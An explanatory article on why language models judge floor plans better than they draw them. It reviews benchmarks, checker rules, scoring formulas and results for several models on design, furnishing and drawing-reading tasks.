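# Why language models can describe good designs but fail to produce them: the gap between recognition and generation

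## What it means to describe, judge and produce a design

The generation-recognition gap is how much better a language model is at judging finished work than at producing work of the same kind. Many papers call it the generation-verification gap. Most research on it concerns mathematics, programming and questions of fact, but it also appears in design tasks such as drawing floor plans. A model can explain what a sound plan needs and can often pick the better of two plans. But the plans it draws may have overlapping rooms, floor space that belongs to no room, or a corridor that doesn't reach the dwellings.

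*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026), a study from the design-software company Autodesk, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, as both a judge and a designer of floor plans. When asked to pick the better of two plans, Gemini agreed with practising architects on 77.5% of about 10,000 pairs. It also had to fill the outlines of real apartment buildings with dwellings, corridors and stairs, and only 33.3% of its first attempts passed the study's automatic checks.

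Subtracting 33.3 from 77.5 would not measure the gap or establish that there is one. Choosing at random would match the architects on about half the pairs (fewer if ties count as misses), while random coordinates would almost never produce a passing plan. The pairs also came from different buildings than the drawing test did, and the standards differed, since the architects chose the plan they preferred and the checks only test hard rules.

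### Three abilities and two standards

Description means stating in words what makes a design good or valid. Recognition means judging a given design, for example as valid or invalid, or as better than another. Generation means producing a complete design that meets a brief. None of these abilities guarantees the others, even in people. Someone who recognizes a bicycle at a glance may be unable to explain how it fits together. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested how well people understood the design of the bicycle and found frequent, serious mistakes, such as the belief that the chain runs around the front wheel as well as the back one. Bicycle experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them made fewer mistakes, but still made some.

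Whether a model can produce a valid design depends as much on the standard for validity as on the model's ability. A design is valid if it meets every hard rule that a program, called a checker, can test. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' checker tests whether the spaces stay inside the footprint (the outline of the building), don't overlap, and together cover the whole floor, each to within a tolerance of 1%. It also requires one to four cores (the shafts for stairs, lifts and services) and one to three corridors. At least 95% of the dwellings must have 30 square metres or more, and at least 95% must carry the right label. None of these checks covers whether a corridor touches a dwelling, so a plan in which no corridor touched one could pass.

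Quality is how good a competent designer judges a valid design to be. To measure it, the Autodesk team asked ten practising architects to rate plans from 1 to 5, largely by how long each would take to correct. A plan rated 4 needs about a minute of correction, while a plan rated 1 may need more than five minutes and may not be worth correcting.

### How a floor plan becomes text

A language model writes in tokens, units of text such as a word piece or a digit. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training adjusts the model to assign more probability to the token that comes next in the training texts.

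A floor plan has to become a string of symbols to be written this way. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues write each space on one line, as a label (core, corridor or living unit) followed by the corners of a polygon as pairs of whole numbers. The numbers are positions on a 10 cm grid, so the corner 160,80 lies 16 m along one axis and 8 m along the other. One of their sample buildings takes 642 characters in this form, compared with more than 10,000 in the construction industry's standard exchange format.

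A layout's length in tokens depends on how the text is split. The open model Qwen3 treats every digit as a separate token, so an average layout takes about 517 tokens. The team built a vocabulary in which each coordinate value is one token, which reduced the average to about 236. Neither version lists walls separately, so the position of a wall shared by two rooms appears in both rooms' polygons, and the two copies must match.

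### A plan that is valid but not good

To show general-purpose models the syntax, the Autodesk team put one small sample plan into the prompt. Its footprint measures 400 by 200 grid steps, or 40 m by 20 m. Four dwellings, a core and a corridor fill it:

| Space | Horizontal extent | Vertical extent | Grid squares | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwelling 1 | 0 to 160 | 0 to 80 | 12,800 | 128 m² |
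| Core | 160 to 240 | 0 to 80 | 6,400 | 64 m² |
| Dwelling 2 | 240 to 400 | 0 to 80 | 12,800 | 128 m² |
| Corridor | 0 to 400 | 80 to 120 | 16,000 | 160 m² |
| Dwelling 3 | 0 to 200 | 120 to 200 | 16,000 | 160 m² |
| Dwelling 4 | 200 to 400 | 120 to 200 | 16,000 | 160 m² |
| Total | | | 80,000 | 800 m² |

The six areas add up to 80,000 grid squares, which is 400 times 200. An overlap in one place could still cancel a hole in another, but the coordinates show that the plan has neither. The spaces form three bands, from 0 to 80, from 80 to 120 and from 120 to 200, and within each band every space begins where its neighbour ends. The plan also has the right counts and meets the minimum area, and every dwelling touches both the corridor and the outer wall, as the prompt requires.

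That precision is easy to lose. The wall between the first dwelling and the core is at 160, a number that appears four times in the text, twice in each polygon. If the core's two left-hand corners had been at 140 instead, the core would have overlapped the dwelling by 16 square metres.

So the plan is valid, but it is not good, at least by the guidance that the same team gave its architects. That guidance sets corridors at 1 to 2 m wide, and the corridor in this plan is 4 m wide and takes up a fifth of the floor. The largest type of dwelling the guidance lists, with three bedrooms, is 90 to 120 square metres, and the dwellings here are 128 and 160. The sample was meant to illustrate a notation, but it was also the only worked plan in the prompt, so it could have made the models more likely to draw wide corridors.

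Repairing the plan takes several connected changes. Suppose the corridor shrinks to 2 m and stays in the middle. The strips on either side deepen from 8 m to 9 m, and the dwellings, already too large, grow to 144 and 180 square metres. Cutting each dwelling in two gives four of 72 square metres and four of 90, alongside a core of 72 and a corridor of 80. The areas still total 800 square metres and the plan is now within the guidance, but every polygon in it has changed.

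### Putting a number on the gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define the gap for questions of fact, and their definition carries over to design with one change. Take a fact with a subject $x$, a relation $r$ and a correct answer $y^*$, such as France, capital, Paris. The generation score of a model $m$ is the probability that it produces the correct answer, averaged over a set of facts:

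$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\left[P_m(y = y^* \mid x, r)\right]$$

For recognition, which they call verification, the model sees a candidate answer and accepts or rejects it. A share $\alpha$ of the candidates consists of wrong answers $\tilde{y}$. The score is the probability of the right verdict:

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(\text{accept} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(\text{reject} \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right]$$

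Part of this score comes free. A judge that knows nothing can always give the more common verdict, so Davidson and colleagues subtract what that strategy earns:

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

If one candidate in ten is wrong, a judge that accepts every candidate has an accuracy of 0.9, so a judge must score higher than that to show any skill. Similarly, about two thirds of Gemini's first attempts at floor plans for real footprints were invalid, so a judge that rejected all of them would be right about two thirds of the time.

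The role of $y^*$ changes for design because a brief has many acceptable layouts. $U_G$ therefore becomes the probability that a layout passes the checker, and the candidates for $U_V$ become valid and invalid layouts for the same brief.

One difficulty remains, which is that the corrected score and the generation score have different ceilings. When half the candidates are wrong, even a flawless judge gets only 0.5 after the correction, while flawless generation gets 1. Dividing the corrected score by its ceiling puts both on one scale:

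$$\text{gap} = \frac{U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)}{1 - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)} - U_G$$

When half the candidates are wrong, the fraction is $2U_V - 1$. If each of the model's answers is either reliably correct or a guess with even odds, this equals the share of answers that are not guesses.

How one corrects for guessing makes a large difference to the conclusion. Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with equal numbers of true and false candidates. Its average score was 0.45 for generation and 0.73 for verification, a raw gap of 0.28. Subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing lowers the verification score to 0.23, which makes generation look stronger. Rescaling that result so that a perfect score is 1 gives 0.46, almost the same as the generation score.

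But that average combines very different material. For basketball games from around 2013, the model produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. That gives 0.68 for recognition and 0.50 for generation. The error margins of 5 to 7 points on each figure are unlikely to explain the 0.18 gap. The paper links such differences to how much text about an event the training data contain. In its own training experiments, models learned to verify a new fact before they could produce it.

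The wrong candidates in a recognition test need as much care as the arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Similarly, a floor plan with half the floor empty is much easier to reject than one with a corner slightly out of place. If the wrong candidates are all crude, a model will score very well on recognition, and the gap between recognition and generation will be due more to the test than to the model. A fair comparison uses the same briefs for both tasks and invalid plans that a designer might really submit.

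### Several attempts, and other gaps of the same name

Generation scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of briefs for which at least one of k attempts passes every check. Running k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among the n includes at least one pass:

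$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 passes in 200 attempts, so pass@1 is 0.25. The formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.948, while the shortcut $1 - 0.75^{10}$ gives 0.944. The difference is small here, but Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut is consistently too low.

When pass@k is high but pass@1 is low, the model can produce valid plans, but something has to pick them out. Gemini's score on real footprints rose from 33.3% with one attempt to 68.2% with five. If every brief had been equally hard and every attempt independent, five attempts would have reached about 87%, so the model must have failed repeatedly on some footprints. In pass@k the checker picks out the valid plans, so the measure doesn't test whether the model can recognize them.

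*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the gain in average quality when a model scores its own answers and keeps those it rates highly. Suppose a model writes ten plans for one brief, and four are valid. If it keeps five and three of those are valid, the valid share rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 0.20. The paper also uses a relative version that divides the gain by the room for improvement, here 0.20 over 0.60, or one third. Developers can use the gap to see how much a model can gain from checking itself. It is a poor measure of recognition alone, because when none of the ten plans is valid, the gap is zero no matter how well the model judges them.

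*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses an even looser definition, in which a gap exists whenever selecting one of several answers is more accurate than a single try. Taking the most common answer counts as selection, though it involves no judging. This works for a sum, which has one right result, but it would hardly work for floor plans, since two valid plans for a building will seldom be the same. Results with the same name can therefore concern different things.

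### Recall and recognition in people

Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between recall and recognition. In a recall test, people retrieve what they studied without seeing it, and in a recognition test, they decide whether an item in front of them is one they studied. *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* (Bainbridge, Hall and Baker, 2019) reports an experiment that comes close to design because it used drawing. Thirty people each studied 30 photographs of scenes for 10 seconds apiece, worked on a number task for 11 minutes, and then drew every scene they could remember, 12.1 on average. They then saw the photographs again, mixed with 30 new ones of the same kinds of place, and marked each as old or new.

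This set-up meets the conditions for a fair comparison fairly well, because both tests used the same scenes and the wrong candidates resembled the right ones. The recall score was about 0.40, but people still had some memory of some of the scenes they missed. When the experimenters named one telling object from each scene, such as the bed in a bedroom, people drew another 5.7 scenes on average. Bainbridge and colleagues also found no relationship between how well people recalled a given image and how well they recognised it, so recognition was not just an easier version of the recall test.

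An older theory explains the usual advantage of recognition by dividing recall into two stages, a search for candidates and then a decision about each. Recognition needs only the decision, so it has fewer chances to fail. The theory is incomplete, because the psychologist Endel Tulving showed that with the right cues people recall words they had failed to recognise. Davidson and colleagues mention a similar reversal in models, the "generative AI paradox", a group of cases in which models seem to produce better than they judge. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, a review of memory loss, notes that recall tends to be harder than recognition even for healthy people, so a lower score on recall is weak evidence of a separate defect. Similarly, if a model judges plans better than it draws them, that is weak evidence of a separate defect in generation.

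### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap, all of which occur in design. The factual gap concerns knowledge, such as recognising the right name without being able to produce it. In design, this includes knowledge of norms like the minimum size of a dwelling or the usual width of a corridor. Davidson and colleagues suggest that one reason to expect this gap in models in particular is that a verdict is a single choice between a few tokens, while an answer is a sequence in which each step can go wrong.

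The computational gap concerns problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. The paper traces it to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Fitting rooms into a footprint with no overlap and no leftover floor is one such problem. Most of validity is therefore computational, and a checker can measure that part exactly.

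The aesthetic gap is the difference between admiring Shakespeare and writing like him. It covers much of what architects mean by quality, including good proportions and a sensible route from the stairs to the front door. No program settles whether a design has these qualities, so researchers have to rely on architects, who may disagree, or on model judges.

A single fault can involve all three. To object to the corridor in the sample plan, a judge has to know that corridors are normally 1 to 2 m wide, work out from the coordinates 80 and 120 that this one is 4 m wide, and decide whether the extra width wastes floor space or makes a generous hall. A model might fail at any of these steps, and fixing one may not help with the others.

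## What happens when general-purpose models draw floor plans

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested five general-purpose models. On the outlines of real buildings, the best model drew a valid plan on a third of its first attempts, and the weakest on one in twenty. The models had more trouble with geometry than with the number and size of the spaces. On computer-generated outlines, most of them usually got the number and size right but still left gaps or let the spaces overlap.

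### The briefs, the prompt and the checks

The test used 2,000 briefs from each of two sets. The real set comes from about 14,000 outlines of apartment buildings in more than 50 North American cities, which the team got from the public map OpenStreetMap. The synthetic set was made the same way as the team's training data, mostly with a program that assembles buildings from tiles. Irregular outlines with many corners are more common in the real set.

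Each brief gave the building's use, its number of storeys, its structural material and its outline, and the model had to return a list of labelled polygons. The five models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The team didn't fine-tune any of them on the notation, so the models had to work it out from the prompt's explanation and the 40 by 20 m sample plan.

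The rules in the prompt only partly match the rules that the checker tests:

| Requirement | In the prompt? | Checked? | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces stay inside the outline | Yes | Yes | 1% |
| Spaces don't overlap | Yes | Yes | 1% |
| Spaces cover the whole floor | Yes | Yes | 1%, and only if the spaces stay inside |
| One to four cores | No | Yes | None in practice |
| One to three corridors | No | Yes | None in practice |
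| Dwellings have at least 30 m² | No | Yes | One in ten may be smaller |
| Dwellings carry the right label | Yes | Yes | One in ten may be wrong |
| Every dwelling touches the outer wall | Yes | No | |
| Every dwelling touches a corridor | Yes | No | |

The tolerances come from the formula that turns the size of a violation, $e$, into a score:

$$S_\tau(e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \le \tau \\ \exp\left(-\dfrac{e-\tau}{\tau}\right) & \text{if } e > \tau \end{cases}$$

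The tolerance $\tau$ is 0.01 for the geometric rules and 0.05 for the others, which the team calls functional. For the size and labelling of dwellings, the formula allows a shortfall of five percentage points from the required 95%, so 90% is enough if a pass means full marks. A plan with fewer than ten dwellings still fails if one of them is too small. The tolerance makes no difference to the counts, because a fifth core gives a violation of (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25, which exceeds the tolerance.

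The geometric tolerance is more generous than it sounds, because one per cent of the sample plan's floor is 8 square metres. If the checker measures overlap as a share of the floor, plans of this size don't fail over a few centimetres. The core could extend a metre into the dwelling next to it, along the whole 8 m wall, and the plan would still pass.

### Where the plans failed

These are the percentages of first attempts that passed:

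| Model | Real: functional | Real: geometric | Real: all checks | Synthetic: functional | Synthetic: geometric | Synthetic: all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.6 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 75.3 | 39.9 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.1 | 36.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.6 | 30.3 | 19.9 | 69.8 | 27.4 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 37.6 | 25.5 | 11.1 | 64.1 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
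| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 39.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Every model scored 20 to 27 points higher on the functional rules when the outlines were synthetic. On the geometric scores, however, Opus gained only about two points and the other four models lost between two and ten. Odd-shaped outlines therefore don't seem to be the main obstacle to filling a floor, though the synthetic set may have been harder in some other way, for example because a few of its outlines have slanting walls.

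Bad syntax doesn't explain the geometric failures either. A plan fails both the functional and the geometric rules if the checker can't read it or a polygon crosses itself, so any plan that met the functional rules was well formed. On synthetic outlines, 66.5% of Opus's first attempts met the functional rules and 30.9% met all the rules. So 35.6% were readable plans with acceptable counts, sizes and labels, but their rooms overlapped, left gaps or ran over the outline. The figure was 36.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.9% for GPT-5.4. When Gemini 3.5 Flash filled a synthetic outline properly, it almost always met the other rules too.

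Even with five attempts at each outline, the models did worse on the geometric rules than on the functional rules. GPT-5.4 met the functional rules at least once on 98.1% of the synthetic outlines, but met the geometric rules on only 52.2%. Opus met the functional rules on 97.1% and the geometric rules on 72.9%.

The prompt stated the rule: "Every point inside the massing must belong to exactly one space." (Massing is the architects' term for a building's volume, here its outline.) So the models can't have failed because they didn't know the rule. They may have failed to find an arrangement that satisfied it, lost track of the coordinates, or only loosely understood what it requires.

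The functional failures are harder to interpret because the prompt left out the scale (one grid step is 10 cm), the 30-square-metre minimum for a dwelling, and the limits on cores and corridors. A model might have worked out the scale from the storey height, listed as 30 in the team's sample briefs, but only by guessing that this meant 3 m. On real outlines, about a third of the plans that Opus tiled correctly broke a functional rule, and in many of these cases Opus may have had no way of knowing the rule. The geometric scores are therefore better evidence that a model can be given a rule and still not follow it.

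*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, points to the same weakness. It gave frontier models room layouts as structured text and asked questions about them. The models handled distances and angles well in clean synthetic rooms, but did badly at working out how much floor was free, whether another object would fit, or how to get from one place to another without a collision. One error the paper lists is adding up the areas of objects without allowing for overlap. A model that made this mistake with a floor plan could miss an overlap and a gap that cancel out in the total area.

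### Valid plans that nobody would want

A terrible plan can easily pass the checks. For example, the same 40 by 20 m outline can be cut into parallel strips. The first strip, 2 m wide, is the corridor, and the next, 4 m wide, is the core. Ten dwellings fill the remaining 34 m, each 3.4 m wide and 20 m deep, or 68 square metres. The strips cover the floor exactly, and the counts, sizes and labels are correct, so the plan passes every check. But the corridor doesn't touch any of the dwellings, and anyone living in the farthest one would have to walk through the other nine to get home.

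On a rectangular outline, a model could pass the checker using only subtraction. The models probably failed so often partly because they were attempting the much harder task in the prompt, which was to put every dwelling on both a corridor and an outer wall.

Some of the passing plans had milder versions of the same faults. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues describe corridors that connect poorly, dwellings with irregular shapes and rooms with implausible proportions, though they don't count these plans. The pass rate could also undercount good plans, since a good plan with a gap of 2% fails even if an architect could close the gap in a minute.

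The team also showed ten evaluators six plans for each of 100 outlines and asked them to choose the best. One plan came from each of the five general-purpose models, and the sixth came from a small model the team had trained for the task. The general-purpose models together got 10.7% of the votes. Many of their plans must have had visible gaps or overlaps, which would put off most people before they considered the proportions, so the votes don't measure design quality separately from validity.

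A check on the shape of rooms would catch some of these plans, but it needs a limit on how narrow a room can be, and building codes give little guidance. Shao (2026), in *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, took the limits from real apartments instead. The main measure is a room's short side divided by its long side, and the limit for each type of room is set so that 5% of real apartments fail. By that standard, 33.7% of the plans from House-GAN++, an older system built specially for floor plans, failed. A plan that fails may still be acceptable, since one of the real apartments that fail has a kitchen 1.3 m wide and almost 4.6 m long.

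The Autodesk test has no such baseline, because OpenStreetMap supplies outlines without interiors. Nobody knows what share of real apartment floors would pass its checks, and it may be well below 100%. For instance, a long building with five staircases would fail. Shao cites a finding that only 37.4% of the real apartments in a widely used collection fully met another set of rules, which covers energy use and Chinese building regulations. The missing baseline matters more for the functional rules than for the geometric ones, since the rooms of a real building can't overlap.

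### How much the protocol explains

The test conditions probably lowered the models' scores. The prompt required them to return only the plan, with no explanation. A person would sketch, add up widths and rub things out. A model that reasons privately before it answers can do something similar, but the limit of 8,192 tokens may have cut this short, because providers often count private reasoning towards such limits. The plans themselves need far fewer tokens, and the longest layout in the team's training data takes 1,902 in Qwen3's vocabulary. The protocol doesn't specify how much the models should reason, so some may have reasoned very little.

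The team's software read only the text between two markers, so a model that wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction was not penalized as long as it finished the plan before the limit.

The models also couldn't write code to check their drafts. A few lines can measure every overlap and gap, and a model given the results could have tried again. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues reasonably left out such set-ups because repeated calls to a large model would reintroduce the cost and delay that their small model is meant to avoid. The scores therefore measure how well a model writes coordinates unaided. That suits a study of the generation-recognition gap, but an architect who wants to know what AI can do with ordinary software would need a different test.

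Each model was run once, with a single prompt. With 2,000 briefs, chance would shift the scores by only about two points either way, so the ranking is unlikely to be luck. The prompt is a bigger concern, because adding a second example or mentioning the scale might have changed the results considerably.

Autodesk, which ran the test, may have a stake in the result because it offers Building Layout Explorer, a tool that does the same task of generating floor plans for apartment buildings. The team's own small model passed on 78.1% of first attempts at the real outlines, but its training had rewarded it for passing the same checks, so the comparison with general-purpose models favors it. The general-purpose models' own scores are less open to this objection, and because the team has released the outlines, other researchers can try a better prompt.

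### Furnishing a room

A second company has published a comparison on a related task, in which the walls, doors and windows are already there and the model has to add the furniture and fittings. Ladron de Guevara, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *BIM-Native Tokenization for Constraint-Aware Room Layout Synthesis*, mostly work at Higharc, which makes software for homebuilders. They compared their own trained model with seven general-purpose ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 50 rooms. These are the best scores that any general-purpose model reached on each measure:

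| Measure | Best from text alone | Best with vision | Higharc's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: does the room have the items it needs? (higher is better) | 68.3 | 65.6 | 98.1 |
| Navigability: can people get from the doors to those items? (higher is better) | 18.9 | 55.5 | 79.2 |
| Overlap and blocked doors (lower is better) | 9.8 | 8.2 | 1.9 |

The navigability score is the percentage of routes that are clear, minus up to 35 points for detours. When working from text, the general-purpose models were better at choosing what belongs in a room than at leaving space to walk around it. Vision closed much of that gap, although the models with vision tended to add too much furniture, which blocked doors and paths. Each figure is the best score on its own measure, so the scores in a column may come from different models.

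Ladron de Guevara and colleagues don't call this a fair comparison, because Higharc's model had trained on tens of thousands of rooms and the general-purpose models had trained on none of them. The general-purpose models got a tuned prompt and an example, but only one attempt per room and no chance to reason step by step. Higharc's model also had a filter that rules out placements that would block a door.

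*AI Layout at Higharc* (Rodriguez Ladron De Guevara, 2026), a post on the company's blog, goes further than the paper by attributing the failures to general-purpose models lacking the necessary grasp of geometry, which the test can't establish. The post also gives different figures, with the best language model scoring 76.4 for coverage and the best model with vision 64.5 for navigability, both about eight or nine points higher than in the paper. It reports that geometric errors were more common with vision, while the paper's best scores point slightly the other way. Because the test used only 50 rooms and the two sources disagree, the broad pattern is more reliable than any one figure.

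### Pictures of floor plans

Many people who ask a chatbot for a floor plan get a picture, which is a different test. Each point in a picture has one colour, so two rooms can't occupy the same spot. This largely removes the overlaps that made most of the plans above fail, but pictures contain no measurements.

An architect studying daylight asked ChatGPT (which used the image model DALL·E 3), Microsoft Copilot and LookX AI to draw a small house for each of five cities, from Jakarta to Tromsø. The architect had to redraw the plans by hand in drafting software, with standard wall thicknesses, before simulating the light. LookX AI is made for architects, but its plans had no recognizable windows, so the architect left them out of the simulation. Two of Copilot's five drawings were too abstract to read as plans.

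The light in the remaining houses varied widely. At noon on the equinoxes, the living room that ChatGPT drew for Jakarta averaged more than 900 lux, against a recommended 300 to 500. Its living room for Tromsø got 9.6 lux in December. The architect concluded that the tools respond to words like "natural light" without any working knowledge of the sun, but these two figures only weakly support that. The prompt for Jakarta had asked for large windows placed to maximize daylight, and in Tromsø the sun doesn't rise in late December, so no arrangement of windows would have let in much daylight. The missing windows are better evidence, but they are evidence about image generators and have little bearing on whether a language model can make coordinates fit together.

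### Newer models, and models with tools

None of the five models in the Autodesk test is among the most capable today, and tests of newer models suggest that the geometric problem has shrunk. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Gallagher (2026) gave 13 models sketches of a simple house and a full set of construction drawings for a different one, then asked for a full set for the new house. No model released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout, even though the sketches already specified that layout. Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, produced a set that Gallagher considered good enough to get a building permit.

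Gallagher gave Opus 5.5 written comments and two rounds of marked-up drawings while it worked on that set, and gave the weakest models no feedback. But Opus 5.5 also had the best first draft, and it was the only model to get the shape of the roof right. The test mainly measures drafting, since a model that turns a sketch into a precise drawing doesn't have to decide where the rooms go. One person made all the judgements.

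*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with tools, though on objects such as furniture and machines. It gave 30 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the name and a picture of each of 200 objects. The general-purpose models then built each object step by step, choosing parts from a pool or making new ones, then placing and adjusting them. Even an object with fewer than 20 parts could take over 50 steps. Most of the leading commercial models got near-perfect scores for structural soundness, meaning the parts formed a stable whole without impossible geometry. They did much worse on whether the object had all its working parts, had joints that moved as they should and could operate.

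This is almost the reverse of the Autodesk result, where the models met the functional rules more often than the geometric ones. But "functional" means different things in the two studies, and counting corridors is far easier than designing a hinge that works. The geometry differs too, because a chair doesn't have to fill a given outline to within 1%. The models were also newer and had tools, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes made the difference. Neither Gallagher nor Liu and colleagues used the Autodesk outlines, so we don't know how well the newer models would fill them.

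In *LMBuild*, models included more of the right parts and gave them more of the right movements when the prompt described the parts an object needed and how they should work. Some of their failures had therefore come from not being told what the evaluators wanted. Missing instructions may also explain the Autodesk plans that broke limits on size and number that the prompt never mentioned, but they can't explain the overlaps and gaps.

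## How well models judge designs and know the rules

Language models know many of the rules of building, and at least one can usually recognize a floor plan that is better than its own. But models often miss faults that show only in the lines of a drawing, and they make mistakes when a judgement depends on exact arithmetic with coordinates. On some tasks, they also seem to be better at producing than at judging.

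### Knowing the rules

Researchers have written several sets of test questions for architecture, engineering and construction. *MMArch* (2026), one of the newer sets, sorts the others into tests of professional knowledge, tests of reading drawings, and tests in which models carry out project work. The knowledge tests come closest to measuring description, the ability to say what makes a design good or valid.

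*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 4,800 questions in Chinese, most of them written by engineers. The questions cover 23 tasks at five ascending levels: memorising, understanding, reasoning, calculating and applying. Scores fell from the lower levels to the higher ones. The models were proficient at the first two levels but had trouble with tables in building codes, complex reasoning and calculation, and writing specialised documents.

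The memory questions are all multiple-choice. In one task, the model reads a word-for-word passage from a building code and picks which of four codes it comes from, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. This is closer to recognition than to description, so a high score shows that a model can recognize a rule but not that it can state the rule unprompted.

The trouble with tables matters for design. One question is about how much load an engineer may put on an earthquake-resistant wall under certain conditions. The principle is easy to explain, but the answer is a number in one cell of a table. Many rules about floor plans are similar. For instance, the minimum width of a corridor can depend on the type of building and how many people use it. A model could explain such a rule well and still apply the wrong number.

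The top level also allows a rough comparison of judging and producing in written work, because the same nine models had to both assess design documents and write them. Liang and colleagues' summary lists writing, but not assessing, among the main weaknesses, as we would expect if models judge better than they produce. But this is loose evidence, since marks for design proposals and marks for assessments aren't directly comparable.

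### Reading a drawing

To judge a drawing, a model first has to read it. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *AECV-Bench*, showed ten models pictures of 120 floor plans and asked them to count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets. These are the percentages of plans on which the three best models got the count exactly right:

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
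| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 34 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 27 | 91 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 16 | 91 | 76 |

Bedrooms and toilets usually have a written label, while doors and windows are just lines and arcs. Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that the models were reading the words and were much worse at interpreting the symbols. Their second test, 192 questions about other drawings, fits this explanation. The best models got up to 95% right when the answer was written on the sheet, but they did worse on questions about where things are, and worst on counting.

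An exact count is a strict standard. Gemini 3 Pro's door counts were off by 15% on average, or one or two doors on a plan with ten. The counting rules were also unusual. A double door counted as two doors, a French door counted as a window, and a sliding closet door didn't count. An architect counting from habit could get some of these wrong. But the prompt stated the rules, so this is another case of models failing to apply a rule they were given.

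In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to professional checking. They planted faults in drawings from real public projects and had agents (models that can run commands and write code as they work) look for the faults. Nomic, the company behind the test, also makes software for reading construction documents, and it ran the agents with and without that software.

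In one task, the agents had to say whether the notes on a drawing correctly described the parts they pointed to. Four models each checked 14 sheets. The agents scored 100% on two sheets where the wording alone revealed the fault, but 5% on ten others where they had to follow a line from the note to the part. Two sheets are a very small sample, but the 5% score comes from 40 attempts and is hard to attribute to chance. The agents had looked at images of the sheets, so they had access to the information they needed.

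The agents also did badly on a task that requires more professional judgement. Before installing a product, a contractor submits its details for approval, and a reviewer checks them against the drawings and specifications. No model scored above 23.1 out of 100, with or without Nomic's software. The agents reported many problems that weren't there, and a review like that isn't much help even if it also includes the real faults. Part of the low score may come from the answer key, because Mankodiya and colleagues acknowledge that professionals could disagree about what deserves a comment.

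Agents often failed on this benchmark because they couldn't find the right sheet, rather than because they misjudged what was on it. When Nomic's software gave them a structured version of the documents, their scores on technical questions about construction details rose by 32 points on average.

### Choosing between two floor plans

Comparing whole floor plans may suit models better than tracing lines, because big faults are visible at a glance. The 77.5% agreement between Gemini 3.5 Flash and architects comes from such a comparison. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues drew each plan as a coloured picture, with cores in blue, corridors in orange and dwellings in green. The prompt gave Gemini six criteria. The arrangement of the spaces mattered most, and overlaps or spaces outside the outline were strong evidence against a plan. Gemini had to note what it saw in each plan, compare the plans on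 each criterion, and then name a winner or declare a tie.

A model may favour whichever plan it is shown first, so Gemini judged every pair in both orders. If it chose the same plan both times, that plan won; otherwise, the result was a tie. A model that always chose the first plan would therefore produce a tie on every pair.

The paper doesn't report whether the 77.5% excludes ties or counts them as disagreements. Suppose a fifth of the pairs were ties. If the figure excludes them, Gemini picked the architects' favourite in only 62% of all pairs. If it counts them as disagreements, Gemini agreed with the architects on 97% of the pairs where it picked a favourite.

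The score for guessing also depends on how ties are counted. A judge that tosses a coin each time will contradict itself on half the pairs and be right on a quarter of them. It scores 50% if these ties are left out and 25% if they count as disagreements. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, Gemini's 77.5% becomes 0.55 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

It's also unclear what the pairs contained. The paper says they came from the data on architects' preferences, but it calls them "model–architect pairs" and treats the result as agreement with architects' corrections. Each pair may therefore have set a model's plan against an architect's corrected version of it. The architects produced about 10,400 usable corrections, which would fit the figure of roughly 10,000 pairs. Such pairs would be easy to judge if the architect had filled an obvious hole, and hard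 if they had only moved a wall.

The 77.5% still isn't comparable with the 33.3% of Gemini's own plans that passed the checks. Gemini can correctly pick the better of two plans without knowing whether either is valid, even if both have overlaps. It also judged plans as pictures but had to draw its own by writing coordinates, without seeing the result. An architect dictating a plan over the phone would probably make mistakes that they would spot at once on paper.

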